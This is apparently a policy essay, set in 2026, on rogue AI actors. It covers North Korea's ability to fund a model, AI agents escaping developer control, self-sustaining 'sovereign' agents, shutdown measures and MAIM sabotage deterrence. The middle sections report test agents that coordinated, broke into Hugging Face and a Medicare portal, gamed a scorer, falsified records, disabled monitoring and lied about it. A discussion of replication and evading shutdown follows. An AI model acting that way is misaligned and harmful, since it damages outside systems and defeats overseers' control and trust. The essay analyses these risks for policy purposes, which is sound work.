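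| Money spent | Price per chip | B300s | Equivalent in H100s | Time to repeat Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All $6.3 billion | $60,000 | 105,000 | 236,000 | 6 weeks |
| The $3.6 billion not frozen | $60,000 | 60,000 | 135,000 | 11 weeks |
| The $3.6 billion not frozen | $120,000 | 30,000 | 67,500 | 5 months |

In theory, the whole sum would buy a cluster nearly as powerful as the world's largest data centre of December 2025, which by Lee's count could have finished the same run in about five weeks. The last row of the table gives a more realistic figure, about a tenth of the computing power that xAI owned at that time. Even that is too high, because the launderers take a cut and the table leaves out the cost of land, buildings, cooling and electricity. The leading companies' spending has also grown since then, and Anthropic now spends $6.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in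 about two months.

A theft of this size could therefore pay for a serious AI project, but the project would fall behind unless the hackers repeated the theft several times a year. Even with the money, they would be short of chips, power, experienced staff and time to work unobserved.

The chips would be hard to collect. Thirty thousand B300s would equal about a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought to China by the end of 2025, and Chinese companies want the same hardware. United Nations sanctions forbid selling any electronic equipment to North Korea. If a buyer collected the chips over several years, the first would be outdated by the time the last arrived.

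Power would be less of an obstacle for a state than for a gang. With cooling, a B300 needs roughly 2 kilowatts, so 30,000 of them would draw 60 megawatts. South Korean statisticians estimate that North Korea generates about 25 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of just under 3,000 megawatts. Those chips would use about 2% of the country's electricity, and the full 105,000 would use about 7%. Kim Jong Un could order that, but blackouts are common in North Korea, and satellites could spot a new building with its own substation and a lot of waste heat.

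North Korea has many capable programmers, but their skill would not make up for a lack of experience. None is publicly known to have run a large AI training project, and the foreigners who have are unlikely to move there. Spies could copy a leading company's documents more easily than they could acquire its engineers' judgment.

A state can give its scientists more time than a cult can. Danzig and colleagues point out that terrorists need room for trial and error, and that a government's backing could spare them much of the need for secrecy. North Korean scientists don't have to hide their work from their own police, so they can train in large teams and fail for years, as the country's missile engineers did. A private group has this protection only if some government shelters or ignores it.

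### North Korea's own AI work

Outsiders learn about North Korean AI mostly from scientific papers, state media and reports by companies whose products the hackers have used. In a 2024 study for the website 38 North, Hyuk Kim found that the government had set up an AI research institute in 2013 and that universities were also working on AI. Their published projects were small by the standards of the leading AI companies, and included work on nuclear reactor safety and a war game in which software learned tactics by reinforcement learning.

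The military has shown more interest since then. In March 2025 state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI. The same month Daily NK, a Seoul news site that relies on unnamed sources inside North Korea, reported that military intelligence was opening a centre with about 90 staff to develop AI tools for hacking. Nobody outside North Korea has confirmed the details. A staff of that size could do a lot with existing models, but it would be far smaller than that of a frontier developer, which employs thousands.

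North Korea's best-documented AI activity is using other people's models. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that North Korean hackers were using language models to research targets and draft deceptive emails. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Koreans had used Claude to win and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies under false identities. Some could not write basic code or professional English without it. Companies can close such accounts when they find them, but they cannot revoke access to a model that someone has already downloaded.

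There is no public evidence that North Korea has trained a model near the frontier or spent stolen cryptocurrency on a large stock of AI chips. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI deputy director, wrote in a LinkedIn post that Greig quoted that North Korea uses stolen money to fund its weapons of mass destruction. Spending that money on an AI project would leave less for those weapons.

### Whether such groups will build AI or only use it

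Building a model makes little sense for most criminal purposes. A gang can download one that was expensive to develop, train it further so that it refuses less, and spend the savings on the crime. North Korea's record fits this pattern. Building becomes attractive only to a group that wants abilities no released model has, and those are the most expensive to develop.

However, the price of any fixed level of ability keeps falling, and North Korea could already afford to train a weaker model of its own. The 1,776 H100s that reached China through Hsu's company would be enough to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3. At $50,000 each, the price in one smuggler's order, they would cost about $90 million, or 1.4% of the Binance haul.

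AI research assistants could matter more to these groups than the price of chips. Aum's leaders had to choose between secrecy and skill, because any expert they recruited might reveal their plans. An assistant that could choose training data and diagnose a failing training run would let a dozen trusted people do the work of a much larger staff. The North Korean workers who used Claude to keep programming jobs relied on AI for skills they lacked, although routine programming is much easier than developing a new model.

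Such assistants would probably not let a rogue group overtake the leading companies, because those companies can run far more of them. But a group that wanted to cause mass casualties would not care whether it was ahead.

Current evidence suggests that wealthy rogue groups are more likely to use existing AI models than to build their own. The evidence is strong for private groups but weaker for North Korea, which has territory, state laboratories and patience. It would be strengthened if investigators kept finding that commercial or downloaded models were used in major crimes, and kept tracing stolen money to missiles. Reasons to doubt it would include the discovery of thousands of chips in North Korea or at a front company with no visible customers, or the appearance of a model that nobody could trace to a known developer.

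An experiment could test the effect of AI assistants sooner. Researchers could give small teams that have never trained a large model the same budget and chips, let half of them use the best assistants, and ask every team to train a model from scratch. If the assisted teams did nearly as well as experienced engineers, lack of skill would no longer be much of a barrier, and governments would have to rely more on controlling chips.

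## AI agents that act outside their developers' control

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked other organisations' computers without being told to, unlike Aum's followers and North Korea's hackers, whose leaders chose their targets. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that agents had escaped during cybersecurity tests, according to CNAS. Such an agent is itself a rogue actor while it is loose, even though the company that made it is an ordinary business with no wish to attack anyone.

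### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. In each exercise the agent attacks a piece of software and must retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, to prove it got in. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and others used an unreleased model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a closed environment. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible.

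Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reconstructed what happened next using about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed that other agents were running at the same time, and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

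Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out what the flags were. They did not submit them because they assumed that the automated scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so submitting the flags would have worked. The agents instead started joint projects to fool the scorer or tamper with the evidence, and these projects led to the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, although early reports said they were searching Hugging Face for the answers to the test.

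One agent acted as a manager and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that received them passed parts of the work to others. Some agents risked their own chances of passing by running experiments to get information for the rest. The investigators describe agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked, always on a small scale.

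These numbers are approximate. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and the transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material, though the investigators say they have flagged any important omission. They could not explain why so many of the agents involved in the attack stopped at the same time early on 12 July, after which the attack wound down.

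Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent and reported it to the police. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward five days later. The attack had begun on a Saturday, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that a serious alert would now reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

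OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference in August traced the behaviour back to 7 May, when the company was testing an unreleased model, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's technical report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage of an internal system in early July. Because an outage is hard to miss, OpenAI had at least one chance to look more closely before the attack. After the attack, on 19 July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed test settings and took private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quoted in November.

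### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, about three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI research model entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). In October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reported OpenAI's statement that it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. The model also reached three other government systems.

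According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI took about two months to notice the intrusion. It found it in mid-August, while reviewing older tests because of Hugging Face, then waited almost four more weeks to tell the Australian government. On 10 September, OpenAI sent five paragraphs to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message on 11 September. The agency told Australia's signals intelligence service on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Altman had met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier that month and, by Marles's account, had not mentioned the intrusion.

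OpenAI later said it had wanted to give a complete account and should have shared its first findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Altman directly, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026). The government was also slow, but the twelve days it took were a small part of the three months between the intrusion and its first questions to OpenAI.

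### Who answers for an intruding agent

If an American spy had entered the same portal, Australia could have held the United States responsible. But nobody in the American government chose to enter it, and apparently nobody at OpenAI did either.

Under the law of state responsibility, a state is responsible only for conduct that the law attributes to it. Under the generally accepted rules, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, this covers the conduct of its own officials, private bodies that exercise public powers on its behalf, and people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It also covers private conduct that the state later adopts as its own. OpenAI's test fits none of these categories, and the company's work for the Pentagon does not change this, because the agent was not doing that work. Control is hard to establish. In 1986 the International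 Court of Justice found that the United States had armed, trained and financed rebels in Nicaragua, but that it would have needed effective control of particular operations to be responsible for the rebels' abuses.

A weaker duty might apply. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the same court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Governments disagree about how far this duty covers computer networks, and it depends on knowledge, which the US government seems to have lacked in June. If another American company's agent entered an Australian system in 2027, Australia could argue that the United States by then knew the risk and had done too little about it. The United States could not easily claim that it lacked power over the company, because it had made Anthropic withdraw a product in one evening. However, that order concerned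 a model on sale, while the agent in the Medicare portal was still a research model.

If an escaped agent breaks into a network in another country, allies can mostly settle the matter with apologies and compensation, but between rivals it could be dangerous. Agents have reportedly also escaped from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. If one of them entered a Pentagon network, American officials would see an intrusion from China and would have to decide whether to believe Beijing's denial. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it only because the agents' owner confessed, and a government that feared retaliation might not admit responsibility.

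National law can hold the company responsible, but not the agent. Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) describes an article in which Adrian McCullagh argues that an AI system can neither own property nor bear responsibility because it has no legal personality. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, would start from the rule that every agent has an owner who is responsible for it, much like the parent of a badly behaved small child. Criminal law is harder to apply, since computer-crime offences usually require that somebody intended the unauthorised access.

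The first large test is a suit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. He argues that developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance and that the company deceived the public about safety. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026), and he is also seeking civil penalties (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

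California alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company then refused to give details of these incidents and answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). If this is true, the public knows about only a small share of the incidents. The court has not yet tested these claims. Even if the state wins, the ruling will bind only a company within a California court's jurisdiction.

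Ownership of an AI agent may become hard to establish. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) examines agents that hold their own cryptocurrency keys and run on decentralised networks that no single person can override. Responsibility for such an agent is divided among whoever wrote it, whoever started it and the many strangers whose computers keep it running.

### What an agent would need to sustain itself

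In late October, CNAS published a separate report with the same main title, *Sovereign Agents*, in which Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers consider agents that nobody can switch off. They distinguish a persistent agent, which escapes human control but pursues a fixed task such as passing a test, from a sovereign agent, which pursues "open-ended, evolving survival". They think sovereign agents will be possible soon, if they are not already. One of the fuller summaries is Hermes's *Guilty On Two Counts* (2026), a blog post that an AI agent wrote while checking how well it matched the description.

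The CNAS report lists seven capabilities. The first two in the table are enough for what it calls minimal sovereignty, and the others would make an agent progressively harder to remove. The right-hand column gives the closest public evidence for each.

| Capability | Nearest evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep itself hosted on a computer | Models can rent servers in tests, but all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's own machines |
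| Change its own directives | The Hugging Face agents invented new projects, but always to pass the test |
| Acquire money and other resources | METR found no sign of agents funding themselves in its May 2026 risk report |
| Grow a population of copies | Models can copy themselves onto the same machine |
| Coordinate with other agents | About 1,200 agents did so in July |
| Resist shutdown | OpenAI's agents have falsified records and disabled monitoring, but not tried to outlive their runs |
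| Improve itself | AI does a growing share of AI research, on its developers' chips and under their direction |

The evidence is strongest for agents' ability to coordinate, and the most likely obstacles are hosting and money. The best-known measurements of replication come from RepliBench, which AISI published in April 2025. It divides replication into 20 groups of tasks, such as renting a server, copying weights out of a computer and setting up a lasting copy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the groups, and in 9 when AISI used only the hardest versions of the tasks. It struggled to pass some providers' identity checks and to keep copies running reliably.

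That result is now badly out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened test network that would have been far beyond Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an agent that can do that may be able to break into servers instead of renting them. No agent is publicly known to have completed the whole sequence on the open internet, from earning money to setting up a copy that lasts. The local copying in the table is much easier. Awesome Capital (2026) reposted a warning from researchers that such copying could help a system evade shutdown, but unplugging the machine stops every copy on it.

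METR's risk report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, the report found no evidence of long-term plans to gain power either. But METR expected agents running without permission to become much harder to remove "in the coming months", as quoted in Daily AI Bites' *METR Study*. The Hugging Face attack came about two months later.

A one-terabyte model needs two servers, which together rent for about $32 an hour and can run many agents at once. If they ran thirty, each independent agent would have to earn just over a dollar an hour to cover the rent, and plenty of simple online work pays more. In 2024 a chatbot called Truth Terminal received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and its wallet was later worth over $1 million after it promoted a joke cryptocurrency. The case shows only that people will send money to a chatbot,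 because its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled both the account and the wallet.

An agent built on an open-weight model such as K3.1 Pro could run elsewhere without first stealing guarded weights. The first sovereign agent may therefore be a weaker model that a person deliberately set loose, and the leading companies' precautions would not prevent that.

### Persistence or a drive to survive

The incidents of 2026 do not show that any model was trying to keep itself running. Dean Ball argued in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the Hugging Face agents were rogue but not sovereign. They did not copy their weights, look for other computers to run on or do anything else that would have helped them survive a shutdown. OpenAI staff could always have found the machines they ran on and switched them off. Ball now works at OpenAI, but his description matches the outside investigators' findings.

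Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, thought the intruder "wasn't trying to break things" and described it as mapping out, with some caution, what it could do (Fortune, 2026). Martin points out that the incidents arose from artificial tests designed to find out how agents might misbehave. On this reading, OpenAI trained models to keep going when a task was hard, gave some of them impossible tasks, and saw extreme persistence as a result. Some agents also risked their own results for the group, which is further evidence against a drive to survive.

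Persistence does not explain every case. In October, according to Boone, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. ABC News reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, and that one agent had falsely denied what it did. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to the training that may have reinforced it, which could take months.

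The sceptics are probably right about motive, but an agent on a fixed task can do serious damage without wanting to survive, and a person can give it that goal in a sentence. In 2023, within weeks of the release of the first popular software for running AI agents, somebody used it to create ChaosGPT, an agent told to destroy humanity and make itself immortal. It achieved nothing because the model was too weak. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning and might be the last. Her view need not depend on the agents' motives, because the attack showed that hundreds of agents could organise themselves for days and get into another company's systems, and an agent with a worse goal could use the same skills.

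### Last-resort measures

In 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND examined what governments could do about a rogue AI that had already spread across the world's computers. He found that none of the three measures he considered was likely to work well, and that all of them could do enormous harm.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids below. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away, and damaged several satellites. Governments would need many explosions to reach an AI with copies on every continent. The explosions would cut off power to hospitals and water pumps as well as data centres, and some protected machines would survive. A nuclear state that had not agreed to the plan might also think it was under attack.

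Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people at once, but it would be hard to do because thousands of separate operators run the network and engineers designed it to route around failures. Even a complete shutdown would leave copies of the AI running on the machines they had reached. Governments could not keep the internet off for long, because banks, shops and emergency services would stop working properly within hours. The copies could resume contact when the connection came back.

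Vermeer's third measure is to release other AI programs, either to hunt down the rogue copies or to multiply and take up the computing power they need. This is the only one of the three that leaves most of the world's infrastructure intact. But a program that spreads by itself through other people's computers closely resembles the rogue AI it is meant to destroy, and its makers might lose control of it too. They would also have to test it somewhere, and the 2026 tests were not encouraging.

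### Denial when there is nobody to punish

Deterrence by punishment works only on someone who fears the penalty. An agent has no body to imprison and, in law, no property to seize. Deleting one copy does not harm the others. Even an agent that tried to avoid deletion would have little reason to believe a promise of safety in return for good behaviour. States have a weak claim against one another, as the Medicare case shows. The developer is the best target, because lawsuits and lost customers can make a company more careful. CNAS wants Congress to make whoever releases a sovereign agent liable for the harm it causes, but liability would not worry someone who downloads a model, starts the agent from a rented server and abandons it.

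Denial starts with developers. CNAS recommends that they test for these capabilities under their safety frameworks, that the law require them to report incidents, and that they work with government agencies to build isolated test sites and emergency shutdown systems. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research propose setting in advance where a company may use an agent, which tools the agent gets, and what it may do without asking. Such limits reduce speed and convenience, and a company in a close race will be tempted to loosen them. The limits would probably have helped in July, when the agents had access to a shared internal system that let them find one another.

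Outside the laboratory, an agent's main weakness is that it always needs a computer. Suppose a population of agents earns 20% more each month than its servers cost and spends the surplus on new copies. If defenders shut down 10% of the copies each month, the population still grows by 8% a month and doubles in nine months. If they shut down 20%, it shrinks by 4% a month. Growth stops when defenders shut down one copy in six each month, so they can stop the spread without finding every copy. But at a decline of 4% a month, a hundred copies would take more than nine years to die out, and the survivors might get better at hiding in the meantime.

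Defenders would have to start early, before an agent has made many copies of itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* says loss of control is likely to develop gradually and argues for agreed warning signs. For a spreading agent, these might include unexplained server rentals, accounts active around the clock, or large transfers of model weights. Cloud companies see these signs first, but a legitimate automated business can look much the same.

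CNAS would organise the defence through a group of companies and agencies modelled on the Conficker Working Group. Conficker was a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. Microsoft, security firms and the organisations that manage internet addresses worked together to block the addresses where the worm was due to collect its orders, and its makers never got much use out of it. But millions of machines stayed infected for years. Blocking the addresses worked because the worm relied on orders from people. A sovereign agent would not, so a new working group would have to clean the infected machines, which the old one found the hardest part.

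Shutting down the agent would also require stopping it from renting new computers. Cloud companies could do much of that by checking who their customers are and closing suspicious accounts quickly, as banks do, though this would reduce customers' privacy somewhat. But a single provider that accepts cryptocurrency without asking for a name could keep some copies running, so the checks would have to apply in every country where chips can be rented.

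## Threats to sabotage AI projects, and whom they can deter

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a plan for governments to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to use spies, hackers or missiles against them. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, set out the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They wrote about states threatening other states, but private companies build the frontier models. A threat that would stop a government may mean little to a company, a volunteer network or a terrorist cell.

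### The case for MAIM

A state with the only superintelligence could design new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might learn to disable their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that other great powers would see such a project as a threat to their survival and would sabotage it before it succeeded. A government that expected this would have less reason to start one.

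They call MAIM the default because they think governments already have the motive and the means to act without a treaty. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the plan, points out that frontier data centres are too large and too hot to hide underground easily, that most AI companies have weak security, and that the supply of the best chips is easy to disrupt. A developer could protect itself, but that would take time and money it would rather spend on the race.

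Under the plan's escalation ladder, governments would start with spying and covert sabotage that spoils a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating one step at a time gives the other side chances to stop. To reduce the risk of mistakes, such as bombing a chatbot service, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to tell one another which projects they would attack, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. Their main example of a project worth attacking is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next.

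Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes MAIM as both a forecast and a recommendation. It breaks the forecast into three steps, with the United States in the lead. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then attack American projects seriously enough to delay them by six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that the forecast is right. These probabilities are one researcher's guesses, but they show how someone can think each step is likely and still doubt the forecast.

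Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect sabotage threats to restrain terrorists. In their view, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is stable only if the most dangerous capabilities stay with actors that weigh the consequences of their actions. They therefore want governments to prevent others from obtaining AI chips or the weights of dangerous models, and from using those models for work such as designing a virus. Governments would track chips much as they track enriched uranium. Rival states have cooperated before to keep nuclear, chemical and biological materials from terrorists.

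This kind of denial is already incomplete, since anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands of chips to China. But denial can still work for models more dangerous than those already released.

The two halves of the plan also conflict. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM might not want companies to reach RAND's security level 5, because rival states then couldn't see into their projects or disrupt them. Level 4 should still keep out criminals, but as hacking agents get cheaper, gangs may soon be able to exploit weaknesses left open for a great power's best hackers.

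### What a threat needs in order to deter

The most useful test of the plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Rahman work. Drawing on research into military deterrence, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for a threat to succeed:

1. The actor cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing a red line.
2. The side making the threat can see whether the actor has crossed it.
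3. It can explain clearly where the line is.
4. It is able to carry out the threat.
5. It is willing to, despite the cost to itself.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the actor hopes to gain.
7. The actor takes costs and benefits into account.

An invasion of Taiwan, MIRI's example, meets the first three easily, because an invasion fleet is hard to mistake for anything else.

The sixth condition is especially hard to meet when the prize is enormous. Suppose a government thinks that building superintelligence first is worth 100 times what the project costs, and the only penalty is losing the project. If sabotage has a 90% chance of success, the remaining 10% chance is still worth ten times the cost, so the government carries on. Sabotage would need a more than 99% chance of success to deter it. A company that hopes to earn five times its investment would give up at 80%. Real leaders often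 dislike gambling more than this calculation assumes, which MIRI counts in MAIM's favour, but a government that fears for its survival may gamble anyway.

MIRI doubts that sabotage could be nearly that reliable. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restore one from before the damage. Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players kept sabotaging each other's projects, but both kept building. If sabotage only causes delay, a government that wants to deter its rival has to threaten something else the rival values. MAIM then relies on punishment instead of denial, which is more dangerous.

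### Objections and replies

Hendrycks and Khoja answered four sets of critics in September 2025. They credit MIRI's arguments to David Abecassis, whose main complaint is about the red line. He argues that an AI that helps researchers a little more each month never crosses an obvious threshold, and that by the time AIs are doing all the research, superintelligence might be days or weeks away. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put months or years between that point and superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also think a vague line can deter. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how severe the attack would have to be.

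That comparison is imperfect because a blackout is sudden and everyone notices it, whereas AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies and no government has publicly said what share would be too much.

Other critics question how a government would know what its rival was doing. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, warns that counting chips and data centres can miss a better algorithm, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. Progress may also be too fast and spread over too many laboratories to follow, and spies sent to monitor a project can also steal from it. He imagines American officials watching China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistaking it for a race to superintelligence. If each side fears the other is about to make that mistake, each has a reason to attack first.

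Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the situation is dangerous but blame the race, which would exist without MAIM. They argue that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce the danger. They are right about the cause, but a policy of attacking on suspicion makes a false alarm more dangerous. The American government has poor information even about American projects, because it learns about unreleased models largely from the companies that make them.

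Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made the simpler objection that a government would lose its AI project whether it gave in to the threat or defied it and was attacked, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The threat would push the rival towards less risky methods and make it spend money on protection, and a rival that ignored every warning would reveal its intentions. This is a sensible reply, but it lowers the goal from preventing superintelligence to slowing it down.

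In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney criticise the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can see missiles coming, knows who launched them and can almost certainly hit back, but none of this is clearly true of AI. They also doubt that China would dare to attack American data centres, since the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. And if China stays only a few months behind, it may not feel threatened enough to try.

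Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They add that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not depend on retaliation, because a state sabotages a project for being dangerous, and the fear of sabotage deters even if nobody can prove who did it. They compare this to the action the United States was taking against Iran's nuclear programme as they wrote; by March 2026 the two countries were at war.

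In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither great power could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and repeats his RAND team's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, and sees little sign that officials in either country fear a sudden defeat. He proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and focus instead on protecting hospitals, power grids and networks from misuse of AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of restricting AI's progress.

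Mazarr's alternative is better suited to countering small groups. He expects many of the first serious AI threats to come from dangerous individuals, groups and systems that escape control. Good hospitals and well-protected water pumps make a city safer from all of them.

### The attacks on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which advises the industry, regards the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

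Chan (2026) reports in *Iran’s revenge* that the buildings had guards, fences, cameras and alarms, all meant for intruders. The drones damaged the structures and cut the power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage. The damaged sites were still mostly offline more than six months later, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Some customers permanently lost data, as Tangermann (2026) describes in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*.

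Iran attacked the data centres for reasons other than stopping a superintelligence. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) connects the attacks to a strategy of responding to military force with economic harm, which also led Iran to attack refineries and tourist sites. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts more weight on the American military's use of such facilities, which Iran's Revolutionary Guards gave as their reason for attacking the Bahrain site. The strikes are therefore weak evidence of whether governments would go to war over an AI project, but they show that a state with far weaker forces than the United States can put an American company's data centres out of action for months.

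They also support MIRI's doubts about sabotage. Amazon lost two of the three groups of data centres in its Emirates region, and banks, payment services and taxi apps there had trouble. Hardly anyone elsewhere noticed, and Amazon told its customers to move their work to other regions. A frontier training run is harder to move than a taxi app because it needs so many chips in one place. But its owner can restart from a saved copy at another large site, so an attacker would have to hit every site that could take over.

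The strikes have changed some plans. Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, that the Emirates was reconsidering a 5-gigawatt AI complex, one of the largest planned outside the United States. OpenAI, due to be its first tenant, had still not signed a lease in September, according to Hindustan Times. In October the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV used the damage to make a threat in *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), warning that further American attacks could endanger data centres and undersea cables across the region.

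Fear of attack can thus discourage companies from building in a particular place, but it gives them less reason to stop building altogether. Moving data centres somewhere safer, dividing them among more sites or putting them underground also makes them harder to sabotage, while MAIM depends on their remaining vulnerable.

### Companies and their home governments

A leading company in a rival state meets more of MIRI's conditions than any other non-state actor. Its data centres are visible and within an attacker's reach. Its directors watch costs closely, and its owners would bear much of the loss from an attack because ordinary property insurance usually excludes war. A company also hopes to gain less than a great power does, so a lower chance of sabotage should be enough to deter it.

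Satellites can detect a data centre but not what its chips are training, so it is hard to tell whether a project has crossed the red line. A bigger problem is whether a rival state would be willing to carry out its threat. If China bombed an OpenAI data centre in Texas, it would be attacking the United States, whoever owned the building, and would have to expect American military retaliation. OpenAI knows this and may count on its government's protection. It would also keep the profits of a successful project, while the whole country would share the danger of a war.

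A rival would therefore probably address its threat to the government. International law does not make a state responsible for everything a private company does, but a country that feared for its survival would be unlikely to settle the legal question before acting. Iran attacked Amazon's sites in two countries whose governments probably had little control over what Amazon's customers ran there.

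The home government might not be able to comply quickly. American officials stopped the sale of Fable 5 in one evening, but the order did not cover training, and no federal law clearly lets them halt a training run because it is dangerous. They could seek emergency powers, or cut off the electricity and defend the decision in court afterwards. China would find it easier to stop DeepSeek, whose staff and investors are already under official pressure. Delaney admits that treating the United States as a single decision-maker is a simplification, though he expects Washington would take more control if China began to attack.

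The US government might also not want to comply. MIRI suggests that a government may let its companies continue because it fears that any interference would make it lose the race. An American president who stopped OpenAI under Chinese pressure would be accused of weakness, and China would have to show that it was stopping its own companies too.

Threats should work best against a company in a small third country. Its government cannot retaliate much, so a great power's threat is easier to believe. That government can also easily close a large data centre, which needs its permits and electricity. A great power can often avoid force by refusing to sell the chips, as the United States did for years with the United Arab Emirates before agreeing to supply its best ones.

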